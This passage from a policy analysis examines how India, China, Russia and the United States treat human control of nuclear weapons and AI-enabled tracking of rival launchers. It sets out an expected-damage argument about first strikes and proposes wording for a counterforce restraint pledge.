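India accepts human control of nuclear use but has not accepted limits on counterforce. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, repeated its promise of human control at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*). Ballawar, a former Indian official, reads the abstention on resolution 80/23 as a demand for rules that treat all nuclear-armed states alike, including those outside the NPT. He adds that India has long called for states to take nuclear weapons off high alert and stop keeping them aimed at targets, and that its doctrine rules out using them first.

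These policies give Pakistan some protection, because India will not start a nuclear war if it keeps its word. But no first use covers only nuclear weapons, so India could destroy Pakistani launchers with conventional missiles, on a human order, without breaking either promise. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a 2026 commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, states that India is developing "strategic non-nuclear capabilities" to deter and respond to threats. According to the commentary, there is little sign that India will automate its nuclear command, and its military build-up is a response to having two nuclear-armed neighbours.

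India also has an argument against protecting Pakistan's deterrent. At the First Committee in October 2026, it said that nuclear risk would not stop it from responding to terrorist attacks (IANS's *We will not bow to nuclear blackmail* (2026)), and that nuclear weapons must not become "routine instruments of statecraft" (The New Indian Express' *India slams Pakistan at UN* (2026)). It described its own capabilities as entirely defensive and shaped by its security environment, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran. On India's view, a pledge not to threaten Pakistan's missiles would make it safer for Pakistan to shelter militants.

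This objection is serious because a secure deterrent protects a state from more than nuclear attack, but the danger remains. If Pakistan came to believe that India could destroy its missiles, it could disperse them early in the next crisis or give local commanders more authority to fire. An Indian government responding to a terrorist attack would then face a greater risk.

### What China and Russia have said

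China has come closer than India to Pakistan's view, though only in general terms. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China asks countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" and not to damage the global strategic balance. An AI system that could find all of China's mobile missiles would presumably count as an absolute advantage, but China names no such system in the paper and leaves each country to judge when an advantage is absolute. Explaining its abstention on resolution 80/23, China told the First Committee that it had always kept its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable, and asked for more attention to the "legitimate concerns" of nuclear-weapon states. It did not say whether those concerns included the tracking of its forces.

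Russia had objected that the resolution left out the wider strategic balance, according to UN Transcripts. Its 2024 nuclear policy suggests that it would add missile defences and non-nuclear precision weapons to the discussion, since the policy lists both among the dangers that Russia's deterrent exists to counter. These counterforce concerns overlap with Pakistan's, but Russia wants nuclear-armed states to discuss them mainly among themselves, while Pakistan wants the UN to be central.

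China and Russia are also interested in the capabilities they might want others to limit. In a comparison reprinted by ORF, Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network describes how Chinese, Russian and American sources discuss AI for nuclear-related tasks. Chinese sources describe it as a way to improve targeting and missile guidance. Russian sources express interest in radars that are better at recognising targets, including for strategic conventional weapons. American sources also describe AI as useful for targeting. This is evidence of interest, not of working systems, but it helps explain why neither China nor Russia has followed its complaint with an offer to limit itself.

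### Why human control is easier to promise

A commitment to human control requires almost no change from a government, because it restates existing policy. Restraint on counterforce would require new orders, starting with the intelligence agencies. To honour a ban on tracking nuclear launchers, an agency that uses software to search satellite images for military vehicles would have to make the program ignore some of the most important ones. The agency would lose warning as well as targets, because launchers leaving their garrison may be the first sign that a rival is preparing to fire. Where one type of truck carries both nuclear and conventional missiles, the agency would also lose track of conventional weapons that might hit its country's troops.

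A narrower pledge would avoid some of these drawbacks. A state could keep counting launchers in garrison while agreeing not to track them continuously once they disperse, or not to send tracking data directly to strike units. Agreeing to stay out of a rival's nuclear command network would have even smaller drawbacks, though intelligence agencies would also object to that, because a break-in can reveal a rival's intentions.

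Restraint would also contradict declared US doctrine. In its 2013 report on nuclear employment strategy, the Pentagon required "significant counterforce capabilities" against potential adversaries and rejected minimum deterrence, which relies on a small force able to retaliate against cities. In its public report of November 2024 on newer guidance, it told planners to be able to deter China, Russia and North Korea at the same time, which if anything gives them more forces to target. The related requirement for damage limitation was still in place in August 2026. A president could repeat the promise of human control without changing any of these requirements.

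### The argument over damage limitation

Supporters of the doctrine want to save as many cities as possible if deterrence fails. They argue that a president who had given up the means to do this could hardly justify that choice to the survivors. They add that aiming at weapons is more defensible than aiming at civilians, and that allies such as Japan will trust an American promise to fight for them only if the United States has some hope of surviving the war.

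Critics reply that the capability makes the war more likely. In the earlier example, the rival has 100 launchers with one warhead each. Let q be the chance that the rival will fire all 100 whatever the president does. If the president waits, the expected number of arriving warheads is 100q. If the president attacks first, the rival fires everything that survives. With software that finds half the launchers, 55 survive, so attacking reduces the expected damage only if q is above 55%. With software that finds 90% of them, 19 survive and the threshold falls to 19%. Better tracking therefore makes striking first look like self-defence at a lower q. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to fire sooner and so raises q.

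The sum also makes Pakistan's warning about false confidence precise. Suppose the president puts q at 30% and believes that the software finds 90% of launchers when it really finds half. If the president waits, an average of 30 warheads will arrive. The president therefore attacks, expecting 19 to arrive, but the actual number is 55.

Supporters of damage limitation can answer that it doesn't require striking first, since the same forces could destroy the missiles an enemy holds back after its opening attack. That distinction is fair from Washington's perspective, but it doesn't help the rival, which sees the same satellites and warheads under either plan. The rival can also build more launchers until the advantage disappears, as China may be doing. The critics have the better case when the rival's arsenal is large, because dozens of warheads would probably arrive even after a successful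 attack. Damage limitation might work against a small arsenal, but a state with a small arsenal also has the most reason to fire early.

### Two kinds of wording

Official texts on human control, from the 2022 clause to the operative paragraphs of resolution 80/23 reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), essentially call on each state to keep people in control of every decision to use its own nuclear weapons.

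Unlike a declaration on human control of launch, a restraint pledge must cover the other state's forces and name the acts that the pledging state gives up. It might read, "We will not use AI to disrupt your nuclear command systems or track your missile submarines and dispersed mobile launchers." This pledge would apply whether the weapon used afterward was nuclear or conventional, and whether a president or a program gave the order. Deleting the words "use AI to" would widen it to cover human hackers and ordinary sonar as well.

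Pakistan's proposed ban on targeting NC3 is already close to the first half of that sentence, but its measure on pre-emption is not yet close to the second. For that measure to protect any launchers, negotiators would have to replace "certain AI-capabilities" with a description of what the software does and whose missiles it is used against.
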